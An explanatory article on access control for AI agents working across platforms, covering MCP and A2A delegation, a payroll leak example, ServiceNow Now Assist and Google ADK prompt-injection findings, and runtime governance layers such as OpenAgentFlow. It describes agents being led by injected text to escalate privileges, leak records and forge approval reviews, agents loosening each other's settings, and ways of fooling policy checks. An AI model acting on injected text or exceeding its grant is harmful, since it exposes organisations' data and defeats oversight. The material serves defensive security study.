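# Tool access, data movement and escalation controls for AI agents working across several platforms

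## Agents, platforms and delegated authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. The model itself only produces text, so the agent acts through tools. A tool is anything the agent can call to read, change or send something outside the model, such as a database query, a command that sends an email, or a browser the agent can control. The agent runs in a platform, which is the product or service that supplies its permissions, logs and rules about data. A company's accounting suite and customer-relations software may be separate platforms, and each may come with its own agent.

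When an organisation runs agents from several makers, the agents have different permissions and data retention periods, and they interpret the same instruction differently. Even if each agent follows its own platform's rules, the agents together can do something the organisation forbids. How this happens depends on how the agents connect to tools and to one another, and on whose authority they use to do so.

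### How agents reach tools and one another

Agents usually reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the model runs. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, and the servers offer tools such as access to a file store or a payroll database. The host keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy, while a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This isolation protects each tool provider's data from the others, but it also means that a server has no record of what the agent has just read elsewhere. The standard's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the web's common scheme for delegated access.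 The protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a host for open-source projects; the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among the protocol's supporters. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove who they are. Another agent reads the card and opens a task, the two exchange messages, and the finished work comes back as an "artifact". Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the caller sees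 the card and the stages of the task but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Agents often use both protocols in one job, accepting a task over A2A and calling their own tools over MCP to do it.

### Whose authority a request carries

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties to such a request into five layers. Each party is a principal, meaning a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority counts in the authorisation decision.

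The authority comes from the employee, who may read their own mail and can delegate only that. The operator, here the employer that set up the agent, supplies the credentials and adds its own limits. It can forbid what the employee asks for, but it can also carelessly install tools that the employee has no right to use. The main agent, or "orchestrator", breaks "summarise the invoices" into steps. It has no authority of its own and uses the employee's, within the operator's limits. It may pass one step, such as adding up the totals, to a sub-agent, which should receive only what that step requires. Under this rule, called attenuation, authority can become narrower but never wider as it is passed on. Finally, the tool, in this case a mail service, receives a request with a credential and either accepts or refuses it. Often the credential identifies only the agent or its platform, not the employee.

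The mail service must check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may take this particular action, on behalf of this person, for this task (authorisation). These two checks are easily confused. A valid credential shows that the call comes from a known agent, but it does not show whether the employee wanted the action.

Having access to a tool does not give an agent permission to use it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification for tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without being told to. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a rising share that take actions.

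Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define three terms for describing what an agent may do. A permission is a rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource. A grant is the part of the user's authority that the agent receives for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is explicit consent to a sensitive action or a wider grant, from someone entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang also observe that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent that is allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it anywhere.

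Surapani and colleagues argue that something other than the model must apply these distinctions. They treat a model's decision to call a tool as only a proposal, which must stop for a check at an enforcement point outside the model before it takes effect.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), written for shared mainframes, lists eight design principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Two of them apply to such checks. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder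 noted that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Agents make both least privilege and complete mediation harder to apply. Least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs, and an agent often finds this out only as it works. Zhou and Zhang point out that two plans for reaching the same goal can require different resources and disclose different information. Least privilege also has to apply at several levels. Surapani and colleagues would restrict which tools an agent can see, allow a call only when the current step needs it, and limit what goes into the call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. Complete mediation is harder because a single action by an agent can set off effects in other tools,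 other agents and outside services, so a check on the initial call may miss most of what follows.

A system can also perform its checks correctly and still produce the wrong result. The classic case comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write files there to record statistics on the use of the programming language. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name supplied it. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked its licence for the directory and let it write, and the billing information was lost.

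The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and could not specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that can be led into using it for someone who lacks it.

Agents are in the compiler's position on a larger scale. They hold the operator's credentials, act for users and read material written by strangers, all in one context. This mixture allows prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In the version of the mailbox task that Surapani and colleagues work through, the employee authorises only a summary of invoices. One message contains a request for a payment. The main agent treats this as part of the job and hands it to a finance sub-agent,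 without passing on the condition that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

Surapani and colleagues accordingly class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, whereas much earlier work treated it as a weakness of models. Hardy's compiler is only partly comparable to an agent. The compiler ran fixed code, so an engineer could in principle have examined every place where it wrote a file. An agent's choice is probabilistic and depends on the wording of whatever it has read, so there is no comparable set of places to examine.

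The unwanted payment is a privilege escalation, the computer security term for an agent gaining or using authority beyond its grant. People who run agents also use "escalation" for nearly the opposite, referring a decision to a person or process entitled to make it, which is called escalation to an approver here. Both protocols allow this. An MCP server can interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before a query that would delete data. In A2A, an agent can stop mid-task and ask for authorisation, and the request passes up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, notes that the A2A specification deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. A vague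 "yes" can therefore leave an agent with more authority than the approver intended.

### The payroll example

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a data leak that, unlike the mailbox case, needs no attacker. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary in its own context, but together they carry payroll information out of the company.

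That outline comes from Chen and colleagues. The rest of the example, including the contents of the table, is invented. Each of the three agents runs on a different maker's platform. The sales agent has not yet sent its email. The head of finance has written, "Prepare the quarterly budget report and share with the team." A company rule forbids sending payroll information outside the company.

| Agent | Tools | Retention period | Reading of "share with the team" |
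|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Reads payroll records; passes results to other agents in the company | 24 hours | Accounting and finance staff, and the agents that work for them |
| Finance agent | Receives results from other agents; writes reports; saves them to a shared folder | 90 days | Anyone in the company who can open the shared folder |
| Sales agent | Reads the shared folder and customer records; sends email outside the company | As long as the customer's account is open | Everyone who works on the account, including the customer's own staff |

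The accounting agent reads each department's salary totals and passes them to the finance agent, which counts as part of the team. The finance agent includes them in a report, on a page about staff costs, and saves the report to the shared folder. A customer has asked why prices are going up. The sales agent finds the report, takes "the team" to include the customer, and drafts an email with the report attached. The sales agent's platform allows it to send reports to customers, and nothing in the file marks the staff costs as payroll data.

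None of the three platforms would log a violation. Whether the email would count as privilege escalation depends on what the head of finance granted, and the phrase used to grant it means something different on each platform. Removing a permission is a poor remedy because each agent needs its access. The accounting agent needs payroll records to do the accounts, the finance agent needs staff costs to budget, and the sales agent's job is to write to customers. The company objects to the combination of these permissions, and no single platform has a rule about that.

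Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty between people. Someone who gives income details to a tax adviser wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They called this kind of control "putting strings on information", and reported that few computer systems offered it and that the mechanisms in those systems were incomplete.

The four main views on how to prevent the email correspond roughly to the four families of mechanism into which Zhou and Zhang sort recent research. The first is to route every action through a governing layer, software outside the agents that holds shared policy, so that the email waits for a check that takes the earlier payroll read into account. The second is to write limits into the credentials that agents pass along, so that any authority the sales agent receives over the payroll figures covers only use inside the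 company. The third is to keep a record of the figures' provenance, or where they came from, attached to them in the report, so that the outgoing mail tool can refuse them. The fourth is to give each agent only the permissions that its task, the budget report, requires, and to require someone's approval before an email goes to a customer.

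## How agents with few permissions get others to act for them

An organisation that follows least privilege ends up with agents that have very different permissions. An agent that reads messages from strangers gets few, because strangers may try to mislead it. An agent that changes payroll records gets more, but accepts tasks only from inside the company. This arrangement protects the records only if the weaker agent cannot direct the stronger one. It might do so by sending the stronger agent a request, or by changing a file or setting that the stronger agent relies on. Harm can also arise when no agent directs another, because actions that each agent is allowed to take can together produce a result that the organisation forbids.

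### Requests from a weaker agent to a stronger one

Suppose the sales agent in the payroll example is trying to explain the price rise to the customer. It can't read payroll data, so it asks the accounting agent for the costs behind the new prices. The accounting agent's platform confirms that the sender is a known agent from the same company. The accounting agent treats the request as routine and queries the payroll database with its own credential. The database accepts the credential and returns the salary totals, which the accounting agent passes to the sales agent.

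Every check in this exchange was correct, but none established whether the sales agent, or the person it works for, may read payroll. The database checked only that the accounting agent may. The accounting agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, except that here another program misdirects it. A stranger can use the same gap if the sales agent reads the stranger's email and follows an instruction in it, so the stranger needs to reach only the weakest agent in the company.

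### ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, personnel requests and similar internal work. Its AI features, called Now Assist, include agents. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published research by Aaron Costello on how these agents recruit one another.

In ServiceNow's Now Assist, an agent that cannot finish a job alone can find another agent to help, even if nobody has placed the two in a common workflow. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery, and AppOmni traced it to three defaults: both language models available to customers supported it, agents published to the same channel (such as the standard chat assistant) automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent marked it as discoverable. A background component, the Orchestrator, then searched the team for the agent best suited to each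 task. AppOmni observed that customers often did not realise they had formed a team.

ServiceNow's agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, unless an administrator chose otherwise, but the text they read could come from someone with far fewer rights. AppOmni's test user could create support tickets but could not read other people's. After an administrator used an agent on this user's ticket, the contents of a restricted ticket appeared where the user could read them. The administrator had called an agent meant only to read and summarise tickets, but a second agent on its team, which could edit records, put the contents there. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, sent the contents of records outside. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

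AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the instruction sits in stored data until an agent reads it on behalf of someone with more rights. Neither agent exceeded the administrator's permissions, so the platform had no violation to detect. The activity was routine for an administrator's session, which had read one ticket and edited another.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports this response. Costello, quoted in The Hacker News, also described it as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position has some merit, since discovery exists so that agents can share work, and running an agent as the person who called it is a common way to stop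 it from exceeding that person's rights. But the default groups agents into teams without telling anyone, so customers who don't want this have to undo a setup they may not know about.

The finding was a demonstration, and *AI Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow's product, lists it as "risk research, not an incident report". CyberScoop also reports ServiceNow's statement that it had no evidence of exploitation, but that statement concerned a different flaw that AppOmni found in the same product. That flaw let outsiders impersonate users, and ServiceNow patched it in October 2025.

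#### Recommended settings

AppOmni advised customers to put any tool that can change records or send email into supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. In the ticket test, the administrator would then have seen a proposed edit unrelated to summarising a ticket. AppOmni also advised leaving off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without review as soon as one of them does. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* gives the default for this setting as "false". AppOmni recommended putting agents with separate tasks in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that edits records. It also recommended continuous monitoring for agents that stray from their assigned task. It had a commercial interest in that advice, since it announced a tool for monitoring Now Assist agents on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

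ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, distinguishes who may start an agent from what the agent may do once it is running, and warns that customers often confuse the two. New installations now refuse everyone access to an agent until an administrator grants it, while upgraded ones keep the older behaviour unless an administrator opts in. This default would not have prevented AppOmni's result, because the administrator started the agents in that test and was the only user who could.

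A more relevant control limits what the running agent may do. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* describes a filter on roles, the bundles of permissions that the platform assigns to users. The agent runs with only those roles that the user holds and the agent's builder has approved. An administrator can then use a ticket-sorting agent without letting it appoint other administrators. The filter would probably help less with the copied ticket, because an agent that works on tickets needs the role that allows it to open them. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* for developers now requires a list of approved roles for any agent that runs as the person who calls it.

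The filter does not cover an agent that runs as an "AI user", an account with its own fixed roles. ServiceNow offers this option for jobs that require more rights than the person asking has. A clerk can start such an agent and have it do things the clerk may not do, without any trickery. This expands authority where attenuation would reduce it. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, each later component checks the identity under which the previous component ran. Once an agent has run as an AI user, later checks therefore use the AI user's rights instead of the clerk's.

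### Google's Agent Development Kit

The Agent Development Kit is Google's software for building agents. Google develops the Python version in public on GitHub, where programmers share code and anyone can propose a change. In *I'll Just Call You*, an account for the security company Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) examined the agents that helped run this project.

One agent could read, label and comment on proposals from the public. Other agents had more permissions and were supposed to respond only to people the project trusted. However, the project's team had given the first agent an account with trusted collaborator status, so its comments counted as a trusted person's. A stranger's proposal could influence those comments, which could then trigger the more powerful agents. The trust check used only the account that posted a comment, so it could not detect a stranger's influence on the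 text.

Lisichkin at first thought the stronger agents' credential was fairly weak because it could not be used to change the project's code. But it could be used to edit other people's comments and submit approving reviews of proposed changes, which was enough to make a harmful proposal look as if trusted people had already examined it. Within days the project added two more agents with the same weakness in the link between them. This time a stranger's text could lead to commands running on a machine that held the collaborator account's long-lived credential and a Google Cloud key. Lisichkin could not tell from outside how much access either one gave. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its AI platform, in a project reserved for managing GitHub.

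Pillar reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June 2026. Google hardened the repository and credited the first report but paid no reward, on the grounds that a maintainer would still have had to merge the harmful change. It rated the impact of the second problem as reduced, because code goes through another internal import and review before it reaches the codebase, and confirmed a fix on 21 July.

Google's reasoning is more convincing for the code than for the credentials, because an extra review before merging can stop a bad change but can't stop someone from using a stolen key. Even for code, the review may still fail, since a false record of approval is designed to mislead the people who decide what to merge.

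Lisichkin is generous in presenting this as the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. The weakness was in a live project, but Lisichkin tested the link between the agents on a replica, and AppOmni had shown one agent recruiting another nine months earlier. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, a security vendor's summary, notes that nobody has confirmed an attack on the real system. However, Pillar gave Google a log of other parties' attempts to inject instructions into the repository's agents, and an earlier researcher had already made the public-facing agent repeat a harmless marker.

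### Changes to a file or setting

An agent can influence another without sending it anything, by changing a file the other agent uses. Suppose the sales agent checks a file in the shared folder to see who may receive budget reports. The finance agent cannot send email, but the folder's rules let it write there, where it saves its reports. That permission also lets it change who gets the reports by email. While tidying up, it merges two contact lists and adds the customer's address to the approved recipients. The next day the sales agent checks the file and sends the customer the report.

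Changing a file that another agent follows is harder to notice than sending that agent a request, because there is no message between the agents to check, and hours or weeks may pass before the change has an effect. The sales agent's log shows only that it followed its list. File permissions are a poor guide too, because they control who may open or change a file and usually don't reflect whether another program uses it as instructions.

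*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that coding agents from different makers sharing a computer could loosen each other's restrictions by editing each other's settings. Preventing an agent from editing its own settings is therefore not enough if another agent on the same computer can edit them.

Agents that share an environment are similarly exposed. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. All the agents in a customer's project ran custom code in one environment, with excessive privileges and files that the code could overwrite. Someone with basic permissions who compromised one agent could potentially control the rest, and could reach chat logs and credentials. Google patched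 the flaw between April and June 2026. SC Media reports no victims, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because Google's cloud logs would have recorded almost nothing of an attack. Varonis advised customers to review their audit logs and inspect the custom code by hand.

An agent's memory can serve the same purpose as the shared file. ServiceNow's reference lists a feature, on by default, that stores memories of past interactions and supplies them to agents in later ones. Its developer guide gives agents on a workflow team a "global" memory scope by default. Neither document describes any misuse, but when several agents use the same memory, a wrong or planted note from one becomes part of the others' context, and they have no particular reason to reject it.

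### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

The company allows each step that leads to the payroll email and forbids only the whole sequence. The email can be sent without anyone making an improper request or changing a setting, and without a hostile stranger being involved. Real leaks of this kind would be hard to count because no platform logs a violation.

A company would probably refuse to give a single agent both access to payroll and the ability to email outsiders. But if one agent has payroll access, another can email outsiders, and they pass results to each other, together they have that combination. If every agent can reach every other, each can in effect use the permissions of all of them. AppOmni reached much the same conclusion about Now Assist, where the possible damage depended on the tools of all the agents on a team.

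The number of links also grows faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, so ten agents have 90. Dividing the ten into five teams of two leaves 10 links, but rules out any job that needs three agents. Team settings also don't capture every link. In the example, the finance agent and the sales agent never communicate directly. The sales agent finds the report in a shared folder, perhaps weeks after it was put there.

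Lisichkin drew a similar lesson from the Google project. A public agent for sorting proposals, a restricted agent for reviewing them and a credential with limited scope are each reasonable, so someone who assessed them one at a time could have approved them all. The credential also allowed each edit and review that would have gone into the false record of approval.

Checking each agent separately misses such cases, and stricter rules on each platform cannot fix this. The page on staff costs in the sales agent's email could contain payroll totals, or the finance agent could have filled it with averages from a published industry survey. Either way, the sales agent's platform records the same events: the agent opened a report in the shared folder, attached it to an email and sent it to a customer. A check based only on these events must give the same answer in both cases, so it either lets the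 payroll totals leave the company or blocks a report that the customer was free to see.

The platform could also check the report's contents. This would catch a table of names and salaries, but it would be much less reliable for a department's total, which looks the same whether it came from payroll or a survey. The finance agent may also have rounded the total or worked it into a sentence. The difference between the two emails is that one contains figures from the payroll database, and only the accounting agent's platform has a record of that.

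## The case for one checkpoint that sees every action

The main argument for a governing layer is that it could observe the payroll query, the report and the email together, which none of the three platforms can. It could then hold the email until it had compared the attachment with what the accounting agent had read.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, put the argument formally. An agent's path is the list of steps it has taken on a task so far, each with its type, input and output. Before the next step, the governing layer evaluates every rule as a function:

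*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is its path, *s* is the step it proposes, and *Σ* is a shared record of facts about all the agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. The function returns the probability that the step would break the rule. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

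Ordinary access control is a special case that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. It ignores the path, the shared record and the content of the action, so an agent that may query a database and send email can always do both, whatever it found in the database. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "Never send payroll data outside", makes a leak less likely, but it is not a special case because nothing evaluates the email or stops it.

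Kaptein and colleagues propose several rules, including one for leaks. The layer gives each data source a sensitivity level and remembers the highest level that the task has touched. If the agent then proposes to send something outside, the rule returns that level divided by the scale's maximum. If payroll is at level 4 and the maximum is 5, an external email after a payroll query scores 0.8, while the same email from a task that has read nothing sensitive scores 0. Another rule returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and no human approval appears in its path.

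The layer combines the scores of all the rules into the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ)

Depending on *v* and the thresholds the organisation chooses, it allows the step, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for example by pausing until a person approves. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of rules can block an action even when each rule returns a low score. For example, ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. The formula also treats the rules as independent, which is rarely true of two rules about the same email.

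The paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the layer. Its scores measure severity but not yet probability, because calibrating them would take a large set of labelled records that does not exist. The framework is more useful for showing what information a check needs than for the numbers it produces.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests rules about a run's history on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, in that order. You can't tell from the final call alone which run is the attack, because the difference is where the account number came from. In one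 run it belongs to a supplier and appeared in the past transactions, while in the other it appears only in the text of an email.

A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless runs. Limiting the rule to transfers to payees missing from the earlier account records lowered those figures to 70.0% and 24%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from all the models in the benchmark, the extra condition removed 75 false alarms.

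History helps only if it has been recorded. Kekatos and colleagues also tried five general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval", which fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rule "no transfer without approval" treated every transfer as a violation.

The leak rule has a similar problem with the payroll email. It tracks sensitivity separately for each task, and the sales agent's task of answering a customer has touched only a file in the shared folder. The rule would catch the email only if the shared record passed the payroll level on to whoever opened the report. But if the layer kept one level for the whole company, every external email would score 0.8 after the first payroll query of the day.

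*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a comparable scheme in which a session's sensitivity level can rise but never fall. The layer checks the level before each tool call and can revoke the session. The paper is right to track what the agent actually reads, since an agent cleared for confidential files may open only public ones, which makes its declared permissions a poor guide to what it could leak. But a session that had read payroll could not send the customer even the harmless version of the report, with the survey averages. To allow that email and block the harmful one, the layer has to know where a particular figure came from.

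### Why existing permission software falls short

Many companies already check permissions centrally, with engines such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar, which evaluate rules written as code. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives five reasons why these engines cannot simply take on agents as well:

- They judge one request at a time, when the problem may be the plan as a whole.
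- They attribute each request to one caller, usually the last in the chain, and discard the people and agents who delegated the work.
- They have no built-in way to express attenuation, so a rule cannot easily give an agent its delegator's authority minus something.
- They keep no memory between requests.
- They return only "allow" or "deny", when it might be better to change the action or ask someone.

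For the payroll email, the lack of memory matters most. A company could attach the session's history to each request, but Tallam expects this to cause errors and slow the engine down.

In the proposed architecture, one component, which Tallam calls the reasoning plane, decides whether to allow each action, using the plan, the chain of delegation and the session's history. The company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data form the other four planes, which enforce its decisions and no longer make their own. If they still decided separately, each could approve an action based on partial information, much as the three platforms do in the payroll example.

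Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, escalate to an approver, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. Rolling back would not help with the payroll email, because nobody can unsend it, so the check has to happen before the email is sent. Tallam would like checks at seven points, starting when the agent forms its plan, but concedes that few agent platforms let outside software see the plan. All agent platforms do expose the point at which the agent calls a tool.

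Tallam tested the decision component on its own, with simulated agents and controls. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the check itself is fast. In a replay of an agent reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside, the component narrowed the agent's permissions. Nobody has yet tested the full architecture with real agents.

### How OpenAgentFlow works

OpenAgentFlow, the system that Chen and colleagues built, has its checkpoint after an agent chooses an action and before the action is carried out, a point that every platform exposes. Whether the agent clicks through an app, calls a programming interface or uses a tool, OpenAgentFlow intercepts the action and describes it in a common format, the AgentEvent, which has nine fields. The last column of this table shows their values for the sales agent's email.

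| Field | What it contains | The sales agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The task or trace to which the action belongs | Quarterly budget |
| Agent | The agent that proposed it | Sales agent |
| Channel | The route by which it would take effect | Mail tool |
| Action type | The kind of operation | Tool call |
| Target | The app, service or object it affects | The customer's address |
| Payload | The content | The message and the text of the attached report |
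| Provenance | Where the content came from | An earlier result from the payroll database |
| Context | Other facts that rules may need | The policy on payroll data |
| Time | When the agent proposed it | 14:05 |

A rule written for this format applies to every agent, regardless of maker. The action itself keeps its original form and, if the checkpoint allows it, continues along its usual route. Agent makers therefore do not have to agree on how their agents carry out actions. Adding a channel requires an interception point and a translator, but usually no new rules.

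#### Policy and execution

OpenAgentFlow separates the "action plane", where the checks happen, from a "control plane" that holds the rules, the session's history and the audit log. A company can therefore change a rule in one place, without modifying any agent, prompt or model. The separation comes from OpenFlow, a computer network design that moved decisions about traffic from individual switches to central software.

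A rule can specify the source and kind of data, the target and the type of action, along with a decision and a reason to log. Chen and colleagues added rules to a running system and tested them on 30 actions, some matching and some not. The system handled all six central cases correctly, but three of the others failed because the matching was imprecise. In one kind of error, the system treated a short run of digits as part of a stored phone number.

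#### Provenance

The layer records provenance itself. When the payroll database returns its results, a wrapper around the database tool records the sensitive values, their source and their kind. The layer later compares the payload of each new action with these values, after removing differences in spacing, capital letters and number format. An agent may attach its own account of where something came from, but the rule-based checks ignore it, so the sales agent cannot get the report through by labelling it as public.

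Kekatos and colleagues attacked their own rule about payees, which trusted any account number that had appeared in a structured field earlier in the run. Adding one line in the right format to the material the agent read cleared 94% of the bank transfers that the rule would otherwise have flagged. For a similar rule about email recipients, the figure was 99%. When they changed the rules to trust only answers to lookups that the agent had made, both figures fell to zero and the rules caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the database or could forge a lookup would still succeed.

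#### The four stages

Each action goes through up to four stages of checking, which Chen and colleagues call T1 to T4.

T1 applies explicit rules. It checks whether the action is within the agent's scope, whether the target is permitted, and whether the action has a serious direct effect, such as a payment or a deletion. It can allow the action, deny it, rewrite it, or mark it for mandatory review.

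T2 compares the payload with the recorded values and checks it for sensitive patterns. This step detects protected values on their way to forbidden targets, and it too can allow, deny or rewrite.

When the rules do not settle a case, T3 uses a small language model to judge what the action means. It can return the same three outcomes or escalate the action to T4. An action that T1 marked for review also goes to T4, even if T3 would allow it.

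T4 makes the final decision, using a larger language model in the main tests. It can allow, deny or rewrite the action, or escalate it for further review. A company could send escalated actions to a person.

The first two stages use no language model, so their decisions are repeatable and easy to inspect. These stages took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average.

### The payroll email at the checkpoint

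Suppose all three platforms send their agents' actions through OpenAgentFlow, that the layer treats the budget work as one session, and that it stores the rule against sending payroll information outside the company. The following run is invented, like the rest of the example.

The accounting agent queries the payroll database. The query is within the agent's scope, so the layer allows it and records the results, including a total of 412,600 for the engineering department. The finance agent then saves its report to the shared folder. T2 recognises 412,600 as a payroll figure, but the folder is inside the company, so the layer allows the save too.

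Next, the sales agent proposes its email. The rules at T1 don't decide the case, because the agent may write to customers and send them reports. At T2 the layer finds 412,600 in the attachment, traces it to the payroll query, and identifies the recipient as outside the company. It denies the email and logs the rule and the figure that matched. It could instead rewrite the email without the page on staff costs, so that the customer would still get an answer.

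The layer keeps its memory after it rewrites an action. Chen and colleagues show this with a phone number from a contact list. The layer removed the number from a calendar entry and allowed the cleaned version, then blocked the same number when it appeared in an alarm's label. In the payroll example, the sales agent could not get round the first decision by typing the total into a later message.

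If the page contained survey averages, T2 would find no match with payroll, and the email could go ahead despite the earlier payroll query. In another demonstration, an agent looked up a contact and then sent an email containing only a meeting's agenda and time, and the layer allowed every step. A rule based on the highest sensitivity in the session could have stopped that email.

This result depends on several conditions. The event must include the text of the attachment, because a file name alone would match nothing. The agents' actions must belong to the same session, because the layer's memory covers only one. If the sales agent opened the report a month later, while answering an unrelated question, the layer might have no payroll figures to compare it with. The figures must also be recognisable. If the finance agent added two departments together and wrote "about 0.9 million", T2 would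 miss it, and the decision would depend on whether a language model at T3 or T4 flagged the sentence.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handles such sums differently. It also works outside the agents, but it records which events may have influenced which others, so it does not need to find the same value twice. One of its rules blocks an external message that depends, directly or indirectly, on both sensitive data and untrusted input. The sum of two payroll totals still depends on payroll data. However, an email can count as depending on a payroll query even if it contains nothing from it, so the method can also block harmless messages. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as formal data labels did and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

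### What the tests of OpenAgentFlow found

Chen and colleagues began with 300 cases they wrote directly in the AgentEvent format. The correct decision was to deny 172 of them and allow 128. Most of the harmful cases moved a phone number or email address from a contact list into another app or tool. A separate set of 200 cases covered a wider range of threats, including payments, deletions and the consequences of prompt injection.

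The comparison used two versions of AgentSpec, an earlier language for writing rules that a monitor enforces while an agent runs. One version received only the pending action, while the other also received a chronological record of everything that had happened in the case, including other agents' actions.

| System | 300 cases: correct | Attacks blocked | False blocks | 200 threat cases: correct | Attacks blocked | False blocks |
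|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, pending action only | 42.67% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.50% | 16.99% | 0.00% |
| AgentSpec with session history | 93.00% | 94.19% | 8.59% | 90.50% | 94.77% | 23.40% |
| OpenAgentFlow | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% | 95.50% | 96.08% | 6.38% |

OpenAgentFlow was right on 282 of the 300 cases and AgentSpec with history was right on 279, a difference too small to establish that OpenAgentFlow is better. Without the history, AgentSpec was right on only 128, no better than a system that allows everything. Most of the benefit on these cases therefore comes from seeing the whole session rather than from OpenAgentFlow's particular way of storing and checking it.

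This result supports the general case for a governing layer more than it supports this design. AgentSpec did well because the test software collected every agent's actions and passed them to it in order. A company with three platforms would still need something to do this. The result also weakens Tallam's objection to supplying an existing engine with the session's history, at least for sessions as short as these.

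Access to earlier events helps a checker only if it can use them. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was correct on 87.33% of the 300 cases when given only the pending action, but on only 73.33% when the earlier events were added as plain text.

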